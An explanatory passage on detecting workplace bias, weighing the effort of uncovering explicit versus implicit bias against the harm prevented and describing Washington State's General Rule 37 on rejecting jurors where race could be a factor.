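Which kind of bias matters more to detect depends on how much harm an employer can prevent for the effort, not on how hard the bias is to detect. Suppose, hypothetically, that it takes 10 hours to uncover a case of explicit bias and 50 hours to uncover a case of implicit bias, and that the employer can stop either one after finding it. The employer will prevent more harm by looking for explicit bias unless each case of implicit bias does at least five times as much damage.

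This would change if complaints and lawsuits had already dealt with most explicit bias, because the remaining bias would be mostly implicit and the extra hours might be worthwhile. But that seems unlikely, since Greenwald and Newkirk describe underfunded agencies that take few complaints to court, and workers who struggle to find or pay for a lawyer.

Swapping names on applications or checking records for disparities can reveal both implicit and explicit bias, so an employer often doesn't have to choose which to look for. It needs to know which kind it has found only when its response depends on the difference, such as when deciding whether to discipline someone.

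Washington State's courts took a similar approach to jury selection in 2018. Under their General Rule 37, when a lawyer rejects a juror, the judge asks whether an objective observer who knows about both unconscious bias and purposeful discrimination could view race or ethnicity as a factor. Kang reports that Connecticut and New Jersey have since adopted comparable rules. Under these rules, judges no longer have to decide whether the lawyer intended to discriminate, which is almost impossible to determine, but they may also block a rejection that had nothing to do with race.
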